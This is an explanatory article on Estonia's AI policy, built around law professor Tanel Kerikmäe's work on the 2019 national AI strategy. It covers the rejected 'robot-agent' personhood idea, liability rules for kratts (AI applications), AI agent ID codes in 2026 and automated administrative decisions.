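# Tanel Kerikmäe on Estonia's AI strategy, the proposed kratt law and the digital state

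## Estonia's digital state and Kerikmäe's part in its AI policy

Tanel Kerikmäe (1969–2025) was an Estonian professor of law at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) who worked on European Union law and later on the law of new technologies. He took part in the legal analysis behind Estonia's first national strategy for artificial intelligence, which the government adopted in July 2019. By then Estonia had spent two decades moving its public services online and was well known for it. Kerikmäe later wrote an article about the strategy, *Legal dilemmas of Estonian artificial intelligence strategy* (2021), with Evelin Pärn-Lee, an attorney and researcher at TalTech. They asked whether a country that succeeds at e-government thereby knows how to govern AI.

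Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee had doubts. They saw AI as a much bigger phenomenon than e-government and suggested that a country should settle its political and economic strategy before it decides on legal standards. Their twelve-page article appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, online in 2020 and in print in 2021 (volume 36, issue 2, pages 561–572). Its keywords include robot judges, automated decision-making, liability, EU competition law and EU State aid, which is public support that favours particular businesses.

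Kerikmäe came to these subjects through EU law. Nyman-Metcalf (2025), in the obituary *In memoriam*, places him in the generation of lawyers who were very young when Estonia passed from Soviet occupation to democracy. His early work dealt with problems such as the return of confiscated property. He then turned to EU membership, and in the early 2000s most government officials had his textbook on EU law on their desks. His 2009 doctoral thesis asked how a state can be a good EU member and still stand up for its convictions. He joined TalTech the same year, and later directed its Department of Law and edited its journal of European studies. When he died unexpectedly on 1 August 2025, he was working on algorithms for resolving disputes, and on whether automation would bring bias into justice or give more people access to it. TalTech appointed Archil Chochia to succeed him as director from February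 2026. Pärn-Lee had already left for public office, becoming head of the Estonian Competition Authority in the summer of 2022, according to *Evelin Pärn-Lee*, a profile by ERRA, an association of energy regulators.

### The ID card and X-Road

The digital state that the two authors took as their starting point depends first of all on the ID card. The card has a chip that lets the holder log in to a website as a legally identified person or put a binding signature on a document. The government made the card compulsory for Estonians in the early 2000s, when there were no online services attractive enough to make people want one. Biometric Update's *A digital wallet is the first step* describes this as a deliberate political choice to increase the number of cardholders first. It seems to have worked. In Biometric Update's *Estonia navigates future of ID cards, digital identity and digital wallets*,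 Madis Tapupere, a ministry official in charge of digital state technologies, credits the compulsory card with creating the critical mass of users behind the whole system.

People now use their digital identity to vote, file taxes, read their medical records and log in to the bank. Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee reported figures from around 2020 showing that 99% of people held the ID card and 98% of bank transactions took place online. Many people have since moved to their phones. In September 2026, ID.ee's *Implementation of ID-card* counted about 1.38 million cards, 795,000 users of Smart-ID, an app, and 217,000 users of Mobile-ID, which relies on a special SIM card.

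The card identifies the person making a request. The data needed to answer it is usually in another agency's database, which agencies reach through a data exchange system called X-Road (X-tee in Estonian). Veldre (2016), in *Introduction of X-tee*, a guide for the state authority that runs the system, traces its design partly to a scandal. In September 1996 national television reported on an illegal "super-database" that a hacker, Imre Perli, had put together. Users could find a home address from a name or look up the prime minister's financial obligations. The database also held three months of call records from the largest mobile operator. Veldre recalls that in Tallinn that year people could look up a badly parked driver's phone number and call him on the spot.

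Estonian officials concluded that each office should keep its own register and request other data from the offices that held it, rather than store everything in a single database. They started work on X-Road, the system that connects these registers, around 1998, showed a pilot with three connected databases in 2000, and have had it in service since 2001.

Suppose a resident applies online for something that requires a health certificate. SCOOP4C, an EU-funded project on sparing citizens repeated paperwork, has documented an Estonian service of this kind. She opens the agency's website, puts her ID card in a reader and types a PIN. The agency does not have to build this check itself, because the State Information System Authority (RIA) offers a common login service. According to RIA's *Electronic identity (eID) services*, it accepts the card, the two phone-based identities and the electronic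 IDs of other EU countries. The login gives the agency her personal code, the unique number that identifies her across the state's registers.

The agency's software puts that code into a standard request and passes it to the agency's security server, which encrypts the request, signs it with the agency's certificate and sends it over the public internet to the health register's security server. There, a program called an adapter checks whether the request fits the agreed template and whether the agency is on the list of permitted users. An agency that has joined X-Road still needs an agreement with a register's owner before it can query that register, and the owner of a register of personal data will normally want proof that the agency needs the data for a public task. If the request passes, the adapter translates it for the local database and sends the answer back by the same route. The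 resident sees none of this and does not have to upload anything. Both sides log who asked for what, on whose behalf and when, and each log entry depends mathematically on the ones before it, so nobody can later alter an entry without being detected.

X-Road handled 2.2 billion queries in 2022, according to slides from EUNIS (2023), an association for university IT. Officials interviewed for Hirdaramani's *Estonia's X-Road* (2024) said it connects over 450 organisations, two-thirds of them private, and supports more than 3,000 services. One official said that when Estonia and Finland connected their population registers, they found that some people had declared themselves resident in both Tallinn and Helsinki and were drawing benefits from both cities. The government's promotional site credits X-Road with saving 1,345 years of working time annually, but e-Estonia's *X-road* gives no calculation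 for the figure. In 2018, marriage, divorce and property sales were among the few things that people still couldn't do online. By May 2024 only divorce was left, and the government planned to put that online by the end of the year.

X-Road does not allow free-form questions. Veldre gives "find all black cats on the White Street" as an example of a forbidden one. Every request follows a template that a person wrote beforehand, for a purpose that the register's owner agreed to. Officials can therefore say in advance what the software will do, and use the logs to prove later what it did. They often cannot say in advance what an AI system will do, and a log of its inputs and outputs does not explain how the inputs led to the outputs.

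### What Estonians mean by a kratt

Estonian officials call AI applications kratts, after a creature from folklore. A master builds his kratt out of hay or old household tools and brings it to life by giving the Devil three drops of blood. The kratt then works for him, mostly by stealing. It does exactly what he orders and nothing else, and he has to keep it busy, because an idle kratt turns on its owner, as Eesti Elu's *Kratid* recounts. One way to get rid of a kratt is to give it an impossible task. In The Baltic Guide's version, the kratt empties a lake with a sieve until it burns to ashes from the effort.

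The officials who borrowed the word "kratt" liked the warning it carried. Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) was the expert group whose proposals became the national strategy. Its chair, Siim Sikkut, wrote in the foreword to its May 2019 report that the country should use this powerful tool responsibly, so that kratts would not do harm if left unattended. He added that 67% of Estonians expected the government to be rather careful with it. The people who started the project had at first used "kratt" for any fully automatic information system, including general, human-like AI, which did not yet exist. The taskforce narrowed the term to practical applications that use AI technologies to perform a specific function. Examples include chatbots and the program that the agricultural registers agency uses to check satellite data for whether farmers who receive support have mown their meadows.

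The taskforce explained that in a traditional program, such as ordinary e-government software, the computer carries out the developer's orders. A kratt has no strictly prescribed logic and has to reach the right solution through machine learning, by picking up patterns from data. At the Unemployment Insurance Fund, for example, a conventional program could check whether a client has worked enough months to qualify for a benefit, and a lawyer could compare its code with the statute. The fund also has a tool called OTT, which predicts how likely a client is to find work within six months without following a written rule that could be compared with a statute.

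The number of kratts in Estonia depends on what counts as one. Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee noted that the public sector had five AI applications in 2018 and a target of 50 for 2020. By May 2019 the taskforce counted 16 in use or in testing. The government's public list later grew to more than 130, but the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) reported that nobody had updated it for two to three years. The list included applications that were no longer in use, and several specialists told the auditors that some entries were not AI, mainly because they could not learn. The auditors sent a questionnaire to 58 ministries and other major bodies. Of the 48 that replied, 20 had built AI applications, with fewer than 30 in active use in total. The survey did not reach every public body, so the true total is probably somewhat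 higher.

Part of the gap comes from how each body defined AI. The taskforce looked at how a program had acquired its logic. The National Audit Office of Estonia looked mainly at whether a system can improve its own performance, and classed any system that cannot adapt how it works as automation. A model trained once on old data and never updated would meet the taskforce's definition but, on a strict reading, not the Audit Office's. The EU's AI Act has a looser definition, under which an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to.

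### How the strategy was made

The Government Office and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications set up the expert group in March 2018, according to *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?"), an essay by Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019) in a journal of legal language. The taskforce's own report dates the group's start to the beginning of 2018 on one page and the middle of the year on another. Sikkut, who chaired the group, was the ministry's deputy secretary general for IT and telecom. The other members were officials, academics and people from technology firms, and the consultancy EY supported the work and prepared the report. TalTech's representative was Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist who had been one of the main developers of the earlier X-Road pilot.

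From the start, the group's tasks included drafting legislation. Invest in Estonia's *AI and the kratt momentum*, which introduced the new taskforce to a foreign audience, named legal liability among the problems the group had to solve. In October 2018 the Government Office put a legal analysis out to tender. TalTech carried it out with the law firm Tehver and Partners between December 2018 and April 2019.

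Kerikmäe and colleagues describe the analysis as having three parts. The researchers first searched existing law for provisions that would cause trouble once kratts came into use. They then assessed impacts and sketched future scenarios, and finally worked on what a possible bill would have to address. They compared Estonia with countries that have a similar social order, and checked their ideas against EU law to avoid regulating the same thing twice. Although they looked across the whole legal system rather than sector by sector, they advised against a general AI law, or "kratt act". They instead proposed targeted changes to existing laws, above all to clarify who is responsible for what a kratt does.

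The taskforce published its report, with a summary of this legal work, in May 2019. The taskforce wanted as many pilot projects as possible, in as many fields as possible, and a long-term strategy only once Estonia had learned from them. The cabinet adopted the Government of Estonia's *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (2019) on 25 July. Most of it is a table listing the taskforce's proposals, with the action, responsible agency and deadline for each. The government also promised a yearly progress overview to the e-Estonia Council, the committee that oversees digital policy. But by the time of the 2025 audit, when Estonia was on its 2024–2026 strategy, the auditors found that the ministry had not prepared a single report on how it had implemented any of the strategies.

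Kerikmäe was in the legal working group rather than the expert group. The taskforce lists 37 people in the legal group, 14 from TalTech and most of the rest from ministries. Reet Pärgmäe, a project manager at the university and later Kerikmäe's co-author on the essay, headed it. Kerikmäe is listed below her as one of two professors, along with Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, who later wrote his obituary. Pärn-Lee was in the group as an early-stage researcher. A University of Vigo biography, *Tanel Kerikmäe*, gives him a larger role, as head of the research group that prepared the legal strategy for AI for the Government Office. Both descriptions could be accurate if Pärgmäe ran the working group while Kerikmäe led the academic research inside it. But the taskforce's list dates from the time of the work, and it supports only the more modest claim that he was a leading academic member of the legal team.

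Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee had helped to shape Estonia's AI strategy before they examined its legal dilemmas in their article, so they knew the arguments from the inside. It also means that where the article agrees with the taskforce on a point of law, the agreement is not independent confirmation.

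## Who is liable for what an AI system does

In October 2017, Estonia's economy ministry was working on a law about the status of AI in legal disputes. One proposal would have created a new legal category, the "robot-agent". Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* (2017) describes it as somewhere between property and a separate legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, as people and companies do. Siim Sikkut, who chaired the AI taskforce Estonia formed some months later, saw advantages in giving AI the same legal standing as people and companies.

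The plans went well beyond self-driving cars. In *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, Emerging Europe expected the law to affect smart refrigerators, teddy bears, broker bots and Siri as well. Marten Kaevats, a digital adviser to the government, said in the article that the first full draft had come out on 16 October and that the public could discuss it. The draft was probably still a long way from a finished bill. In March 2018 Estonia's Government Office, in *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy*, gave the new expert group the job of preparing a bill to allow fully autonomous systems in all areas of life. Later that year Invest in Estonia told foreign readers to expect a draft of the "kratt law" in parliament by June 2019.

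### The case for a robot-agent

Supporters of the law wanted to avoid regulating AI sector by sector. If parliament writes one rule for delivery robots and another for trading programs, it will soon need a third for the next kind of system. Invest in Estonia reported that by 2018 opinion was leaning towards a single rule on algorithmic liability. The most discussed idea was a separate legal status for algorithms, similar to that of companies, which the agency considered one of the more future-proof options.

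The comparison with companies is the best part of the case for giving AI systems legal personhood. The law lets a company own property, sign contracts and appear in court because this is useful, not because anyone thinks it has a mind. Someone harmed by a large firm, for example, does not have to find the employee who made the mistake. An AI system with a similar status could hold a fund or an insurance policy, and the victim could claim against that without first working out whether the programmer, the data supplier or the user was at fault.

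This becomes more attractive if systems keep changing after their makers sell them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, the Estonian attorneys Luik and Kinkar (2025) point out that once AI develops itself further, its errors may no longer be attributable to its creator, and that there may be AI that nobody directly controls or possesses. They do not rule out a third kind of legal person in the future, but they think it would require a major revision of EU law.

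Sikkut also thought Estonia "could be one of the trailblazers," according to IBTimes UK's *Estonia working on legislation to give robots and AI legal status*, but he needed political support first. The law firm analysing the idea for the government objected that giving robots rights and duties went against Europe's humanist history of law. That is not a very strong objection, since companies aren't human and have had rights and duties for centuries.

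### Why the lawyers rejected it

The lawyers whose analysis Estonia's AI Taskforce summarised in its report raised a better objection. They concluded that legal personality would create only a false sense of certainty and would not solve the problem of liability.

A robot has no salary or savings. If a delivery robot with legal personality breaks a pedestrian's leg, she can sue the robot and win, but she will collect nothing unless the owner, the maker or an insurer provides the money. Parliament therefore still has to decide which of them must pay. She could even end up worse off if the owner were able to argue that she should have sued the robot instead. Supporters of legal personality can reply that the law could require every robot to carry insurance, but it can just as well require owners to insure their robots without making the robots legal persons.

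The taskforce had two further reasons. First, it described kratts as human tools that perform tasks set by people and express human intentions directly or indirectly, even when a person has given them seemingly a lot of freedom. Second, it knew of no "super agent", a system that operates independently with its own intentions.

The lawyers rejected both legal personality and a single kratt act on these grounds, but the argument is weaker against a single act. Parliament could pass one general law that treats all AI systems as tools. The EU's later AI Act comes close to this and does not make software a legal person. Nyman-Metcalf gives more convincing reasons in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. She reports that the study found the issues too disparate for one law and the technology, in many cases, too undeveloped to regulate meaningfully.

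In their 2019 essay, Kerikmäe and colleagues repeated the tool argument and were firmer about the super agent, or "superkratt", which they thought impossible at present and in the near future. Confusingly, they also used "superkratt" for much more ordinary systems, such as medical ones, that directly affect people's life and health. They saw no need to regulate super agents yet, but wanted further study of the more ordinary systems. Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee later wrote, more cautiously, that the experts did not rule out independent AI arriving one day, but saw no justification for regulating things that had not yet happened. Kerikmäe returned to the subject in 2020 with a different set of co-authors, including Müürsepp, in *Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*.

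### What they proposed instead

The lawyers' alternative to legal personality was attribution, a rule that treats what a system does as the act of a particular person or authority. Estonia's AI Taskforce wanted the law to treat a kratt's actions as a public authority's own when the authority uses the kratt to carry out its tasks. The authority could not escape liability by blaming the developer's mistake or errors in the data. If it had not taken sufficient measures, before launch and during use, to ensure that the kratt worked as required, the law would treat the damage as if the authority had caused it wrongfully. This is a good rule for the person harmed, who has no contract with the software firm and often doesn't know which firm it was. Kerikmäe and colleagues also expected it to increase people's trust in the state.

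For private users, the taskforce report recommends that a kratt's actions count as those of the person or company using it, while the essay says only that such a general rule is worth considering. The rationale is that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the cost of its errors, even if nobody could have predicted them. A user who has compensated the victim may then be able to recover some of the money from the developer or manufacturer.

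Attribution establishes whose act it was, but the victim may still have to prove that the user was careless. Strict liability, a duty to pay for damage even without fault, removes that requirement. Estonian law applies it to sources of increased danger, such as motor vehicles and nuclear power plants. The person responsible can avoid paying only in a case of force majeure, an event outside their control that they could not reasonably have foreseen or avoided.

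The taskforce did not want to put all AI into this category, because software is not dangerous in itself. It suggested considering strict liability for sensitive uses, such as medical applications and service robots, at least where they could kill or injure people. Voluntary or compulsory insurance could then cover the cost. Kerikmäe and colleagues found that insurance would mostly reduce risks and encourage innovation. Neither group called for a special statute straight away, and the taskforce preferred to let judges decide case by case. This approach is flexible, but the first injured person has to go to court to find out which rule applies.

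The lawyers proposed a different solution for criminal law. A person can commit a crime through someone else, such as an unsuspecting courier who delivers a bomb. The courier is called the instrument, and in Estonian law only a human being could be one. The proposal extended the term to kratts, so that a court could convict the person who used a kratt to commit an offence. If a company used a kratt for its own benefit, both the company and the manager with the most immediate control over the kratt would be liable. The taskforce also wanted to make it punishable to create a kratt that threatens property or the environment.

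The last problem concerned consumers. Anyone claiming compensation has to prove the damage, the act or omission that caused it, the link between the two, and that the act was unlawful. Estonia's AI Taskforce feared that this might be technologically impossible for a consumer facing an AI system, and wanted the rules on the burden of proof reviewed. Manufacturers already faced stricter liability for defective products, but under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer does not have to pay if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. EU law allowed countries to drop this defence, and five had done so at least in part, but Estonia had kept it. Kerikmäe and colleagues advised waiting for the European Commission on the liability of manufacturers in general.

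### A worked example

Suppose a private clinic uses a self-learning program to set doses of a blood thinner. The program sets a dose too high, and a patient has a serious bleed.

The patient turns first to the clinic, as the program's user. Under the attribution rule the dose is the clinic's own act, so the clinic cannot defend itself by saying that the software set it. She may still have to show that the clinic was careless, perhaps because nobody checked unusual doses. She does not have to show this if a court accepts the program as a source of increased danger. Kerikmäe and colleagues also suggested considering a wider legal definition of a health service, which would help her. It would include procedures that a kratt helps to carry out, some of which may not need a doctor.

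She can also sue the manufacturer, but she has to show that the program was defective and that the defect, rather than her illness or another drug, caused the bleed. The manufacturer may reply that nobody could have discovered the defect when the program went on sale. This could well be true of a program that has been learning from patients ever since, in which case she could claim only from the clinic.

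Insurance does not guarantee compensation. Luik and Kinkar explain that a liability insurer never owes more than the person it insures, so if the manufacturer has a valid defence, its insurer pays nothing either. The clinic's insurer pays if the clinic is liable. Strict liability for the clinic, backed by insurance, is therefore the most reliable route to compensation, and the clinic or its insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Making the program a legal person would add a fourth defendant whose money would have to come from the other three.

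### Self-driving vehicles

Strict liability and compulsory insurance already work together for cars. Since 2017 companies have been allowed to test self-driving vehicles on Estonian roads, as long as a driver inside can take over at any time. Kerikmäe and Pärn-Lee noted that the government had postponed letting such vehicles into traffic on the same terms as other vehicles until it had adopted the legal changes on AI in general. Trials went ahead anyway, and according to Luik and Kinkar, fully autonomous buses have been tested on public routes since 2020.

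The two attorneys concentrate on the top two levels of the standard six-level scale of automation, where the car no longer needs the driver's attention in most or all conditions. If the person in charge ignores the manufacturer's instructions, that person is liable, as with any car. If the software or a sensor fails, liability depends on the country. Where the law makes the owner strictly liable, the owner is liable even without being at fault. Compulsory motor insurance already generally covers crashes caused by a badly made tyre, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

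Hacking is the hardest case because the victim might get nothing. In most legal systems, the driver could plead force majeure after an obvious attack, which rules out even strict liability. Luik and Kinkar rejected both compulsory cyber insurance and compulsory insurance for manufacturers. Cyber insurance would cover only some accidents and would burden owners with several contracts for one car. Insurance for manufacturers would often fail because of the development-risk defence. It would also be hard in practice to say which cars need it, since a manufacturer might sell higher levels of automation by subscription, so that the same car needs a driver one month and not the next.

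They would rather extend existing motor insurance to the new risks. This seems right for cars, because every owner already has a policy and victims anywhere in the EU can claim directly from the insurer. There is no such insurance system for a shop's chatbot or a program that buys plane tickets.

### Agents that act for people

The tool argument is easier to accept for a dosing program than for the AI agents of 2026, which carry out whole tasks on their own. In Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Liina Vahtras, Estonia's economy minister, described how people use agents to check their bank balances, analyse their emails, and find and buy cheap flights with their credit card details.

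In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) explained that users would be able to give an agent limited powers, such as viewing data without changing it or drawing up payments up to a certain amount. To many readers abroad this looked like a return to the robot-agent idea, and Bloomberg's *Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers* (2026) presented it that way. Luukas Ilves, a former government chief information officer, disagreed in *Built for Delegation* (2026). He wrote that the aim was to extend Estonia's existing system of delegated authority to agents, and that the country was "not (now)" trying to give them rights or legal personhood, which leaves some room for doing so later.

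The modest bill that followed will at first let each person register one agent, with a code that ties it to that person in a shared register. Companies will have to wait to register agents. Vahtras said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own. The ministry allowed only 12 days for consultation, the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The cabinet still approved it on 12 November, as an amendment to the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026).

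Nine years after the robot-agent proposal, Estonia is following the taskforce's approach, in which an agent always acts for somebody. It has changed its position on one point, a central register of autonomous systems, which the taskforce saw no need for in 2019 and called unreasonable anticipatory regulation.

A register shows whose agent acted but does not prove that the owner authorised the act. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's e-government, told the broadcaster ERR that an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an ID card. According to Daily Baltic, he warned that weakly secured agents with broad powers could lower security overall. They would also cause trouble in court, where an owner could plausibly say that someone else had taken over the agent.

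### When nobody intended the act

Even a secure agent can do something its owner never wanted. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Rome and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket to Rome, Georgia. Under the rule for private users, the purchase is the user's own act. That may be harsh, but the airline could not have known about the mistake, and the user chose to use the agent. If the agent damages someone else's property, the case for holding the user responsible is even stronger.

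Attributing an AI system's actions to a person does not depend on the claim that the system expresses human intentions. Dog owners are liable for bites they did not intend, and the law does not have to treat the dog as carrying out their wishes. The taskforce drew on the rules about keeping animals when it discussed strict liability. Its practical proposals could therefore still work even if its description of kratts as tools stopped being true.

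Criminal law is different, because committing a crime through an instrument implies that somebody wanted the crime. Kerikmäe and colleagues mention that the experts discussed what to do if a kratt learns bad things by itself, but they give no answer. A court could punish a person for carelessness where that is a crime, or for creating something dangerous if parliament adopted the taskforce's proposal. Otherwise there may be nobody to convict. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a responsibility gap.

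Attributing an AI system's acts to its owner also works poorly when many systems cause harm together. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated trading programs reacted to one another and made the swings worse. A court could easily identify which firm owned each program. But if each trade was lawful and would have done little harm alone, the court could not decide from ownership alone who should compensate the investors who sold at the bottom. Similar cases could arise outside the stock market if large numbers of AI agents buy and sell for their owners.

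### How EU law took over

Parliament never passed a general kratt act. A ministry returned to the subject in August 2020 with a paper on possible rules for algorithmic systems. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to Nyman-Metcalf, the Estonian government then abandoned the idea of a general national law and worked on the EU text instead.

This made sense for a small country in a common market, but the AI Act does not settle who is liable for what an AI system does, which Estonians had been asking since 2017. It sets requirements for AI systems, with the heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Luik and Kinkar note that it does not cover liability for damage or compensation. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

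The EU tried to regulate liability separately. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance and liability rules for the "operators" of AI systems, meaning both the user who benefits from a system and the firm that keeps it running in the background. The Commission did not turn this into law, but in September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let victims ask a court for access to evidence. It would also have made courts presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did, unless the defendant proved otherwise. This was close to what the taskforce had wanted for consumers. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, and Luik and Kinkar blame the differences between national legal systems.

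The new Product Liability Directive did become law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into effect. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. This would help the patient with the bleed, but only if the manufacturer put the dosing program on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can still use the development-risk defence unless a country opts out. The directive covers claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so whether the clinic or a public authority that relied on a faulty kratt has to pay still depends on Estonian law.

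## Decisions made by machine in public offices and courts

Under the taskforce's rule, a public authority has to answer for its kratts' mistakes. Estonia also has to settle in law whether software may issue administrative acts at all. These are binding decisions by a public authority in an individual case, such as granting a benefit or ordering a factory to close. Parliament wrote the Administrative Procedure Act with human officials in mind, who have to look for the relevant facts on their own initiative, hear the person concerned, weigh the case where the law gives them a choice, explain their decision and sign it.

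An electronic seal can replace the signature. In *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, Pilving and Mikiver (2020) examined how far software could take over the other duties. Ivo Pilving chaired the Administrative Law Chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court and Monika Mikiver was an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, but both wrote in a personal capacity.

### A pensioner's allowance and a fish factory

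In October 2018 the state automatically paid an allowance to 79,370 pensioners who lived alone. Eligibility depended on facts already in the registers, such as age and address. Checking these facts requires no judgement, and a pensioner who isn't paid can find out which condition she didn't meet.

Several Estonian laws already allow automated decisions. Since January 2019 the tax authority has been able to refund overpaid tax, demand interest or register a business for VAT without an official's involvement. When someone applies online to register as unemployed, the Unemployment Insurance Fund's system checks the state registers and issues the decision if no further information is needed. The fund tells the applicant that the decision was automatic and that she may ask for an explanation or challenge it.

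The drafters of the tax rule did not mean it to cover decisions that involve discretion, which is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances. But as Pilving and Mikiver point out, the law does not state this limit. The finance minister's list of permitted automatic decisions includes letting a taxpayer pay a debt in instalments, which would normally call for some judgement. In practice, the authority sets criteria in advance, the software approves applicants who meet them, and an official considers the other applications and gives reasons.

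Such criteria are much harder to set for a fish-processing plant infected with a dangerous bacterium, an example that Pilving and Mikiver work through. The food authority has to weigh consumers' health against the owner's freedom to run a business. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy expressed such choices as a formula. For each side, one multiplies the severity of the harm (I), the general importance of the principle (W) and the probability of the harm (R), then divides the result for health by the result for business. If the answer is above 1, the authority should close the plant.

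Suppose that both principles are equally important, that illness or death counts as 4 and bankruptcy as 2, and that closing the plant would certainly bankrupt the owner. The formula then gives 4R divided by 2, where R is the chance of harm to consumers, so the authority should close the plant if R is above 50%. If bankruptcy counts as only 1, the threshold falls to 25%. A learning system might estimate R from earlier outbreaks, although there may be too few similar cases to learn from. But the system could not learn from outbreaks whether bankruptcy should count as 2 or 1, because that is a value judgement.

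The owner may also know something that isn't in any database. Pilving and Mikiver give the example of predicting whether a man will do his weekly workout. Years of data suggest that he will, but he has just broken his leg. An official can learn such facts by asking, which is one purpose of the right to a hearing.

### Reasons that a court can check

An administrative act has to state its legal and factual basis and, where the authority had discretion, the main reasons for its choice. An authority that uses power over someone has to show that it is acting lawfully, whereas private people can use their freedom without explaining themselves.

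A learning system's decisions are hard to explain in legal terms because they depend on many numerical weights fitted to past cases, and none of these weights needs to correspond to a condition in a statute. In 2011, the American city of Houston began using an algorithm to end teachers' contracts. When the teachers went to court, the school administrator could not explain how the algorithm worked and said that he neither owned nor controlled the technology.

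Developers have methods for finding out what influenced a result, such as changing one piece of information and keeping the rest the same. Suppose a program refuses a 54-year-old a training grant but would have approved the same application from a 34-year-old. The test shows that age mattered, but not that the law allows it to matter or why it should have decided this case. Pilving and Mikiver say that such methods get only halfway to a legal justification.

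In parole cases, Estonian courts have rejected partly automated risk assessments that came without reasons, saying that these "mean nothing in the eyes of the court". According to Pilving and Mikiver, giving judges the program's code would not help much, because judges would need experts to analyse it and the authority is responsible for making sure that its own decisions are lawful.

Pilving and Mikiver also thought it naive to expect that a kratt would soon understand legal texts or take part in a reasoned debate. This claim is much weaker now that language models write competent legal arguments. Their insistence on genuine reasons has held up better, because a language model can write a convincing justification for a score that another program calculated on quite different grounds, and a judge who reads only the justification would not notice. Their own standard, an "administrative Turing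 test", would not detect this. A decision passes that test if people cannot tell whether AI helped to make it, so good writing might be enough.

### A general power to automate

Kerikmäe and colleagues were more willing to let machines decide. They wanted to drop pointless requirements for human action. Authorities would have to tell people when a machine had made a decision and on what parameters, and a human would remain the final level of review. In its 2019 report to the government, Kerikmäe's group proposed adding a general power to the Administrative Procedure Act. Under the wording Pilving and Mikiver quote, any authority could issue an administrative act automatically, without a person directly intervening on its behalf.

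They thought such an unlimited power might violate the constitution, which requires the state to act on the basis of law. Licensing, immigration and social benefits raise different problems, so parliament should decide for each field what may be automated and with what safeguards. They saw no need for a special law if software only helps an official prepare a decision, but an official who just approves whatever the software produces may need parliament's permission.

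The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are less worried about replacing human officials. They argue that machine learning without a hearing could in some situations be more accurate on average than officials who hold one. Pilving and Mikiver reply that a person whose case falls within the margin of error is still entitled to a lawful decision in her own case, however good the statistics are.

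The Estonian authors are closer to each other than this suggests. Pilving and Mikiver accept full automation for fairly routine decisions that benefit the applicant and do not harm the public, as long as the applicant can ask for human review, for example by requesting a decision by an official within a month. They want an official to examine the arguments and write the reasons in moderately complex cases, and to take full responsibility for the most complex ones.

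Reviewing a decision afterwards works well for someone who has been refused a small payment, because she knows about the refusal and can usually wait for a correction. It works badly for the owner of the fish plant, who may be bankrupt by the time an official looks at the case. It also does little for people living near a new quarry if nobody asked them before the software approved the permit. Pilving and Mikiver therefore have the better argument for decisions like these.

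### The plan of August 2020

The Ministry of Justice sided with them when it set out its plan for a law in *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (Justiitsministeerium, 2020), a legislative-intent document, which an Estonian ministry writes before it drafts a bill. Mikiver was the official responsible for the document, so it does not independently support her article. The ministry listed Kerikmäe's summary of the legal analysis as the only existing study, but warned that the general power his group wanted could be unconstitutional.

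The ministry's plan covered both kratts and programs that cannot learn, because the latter can violate people's rights too. In Spain, 500,000 people did not receive an electricity subsidy because of an algorithm's decision, though they would have been entitled to it under certain conditions. The program applied fixed rules, so anyone with the code could compare it with the law. A court case over access to the code was under way at the time, and Civio, the foundation that brought it, won access in Spain's Supreme Court in September 2025. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people, and its error rate later turned out to be 10–15%.

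Estonia's Ministry of Justice proposed a new law for both the public and private sectors, with stricter rules for high-risk systems. In the public sector, these would mainly be systems that profile people or help to make decisions with legal effects. Whoever used such a system would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights in writing, explain its logic to people in advance and keep it under human oversight. For oversight, it would be enough to test periodically that a learning system had not begun to act unlawfully, and a person would not have to check every decision.

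The rules for administrative acts were narrower. An authority could issue one automatically only if the decision involved no discretion and a specific law allowed it. The recipient would have to be able to see that the decision was automatic, and the authority would have to name the parameter that caused any refusal. The last rule suits a program with fixed conditions much better than a learning system, in which hundreds of factors may each contribute a little to the outcome.

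The ministry admitted that it had no evidence of widespread violations by the systems already in use in Estonia and was legislating against future risks. It hoped to have the general law in force in 2022, but work on the EU's rules replaced it, as happened with the kratt act. A separate bill on administrative procedure, 634 SE, reached parliament but lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2023.

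### The general power returns

The ministry's next draft, sent out for comment in late 2025, would instead let any authority with the power to issue an administrative act do so automatically, without permission in a specific law. Kerikmäe's group had proposed substantially the same rule six years earlier. The draft would also allow automation where the authority has discretion or has to interpret an open-ended legal term.

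The ministry argued that software can exercise discretion if people standardise the considerations beforehand. For example, a program could use the length of the delay, any earlier delays and the taxpayer's history to decide whether to charge interest on a late tax payment. An official would check the result if the taxpayer asked. The ministry added that officials also make mistakes and fail to give reasons, and that a good algorithm could increase the share of lawful decisions.

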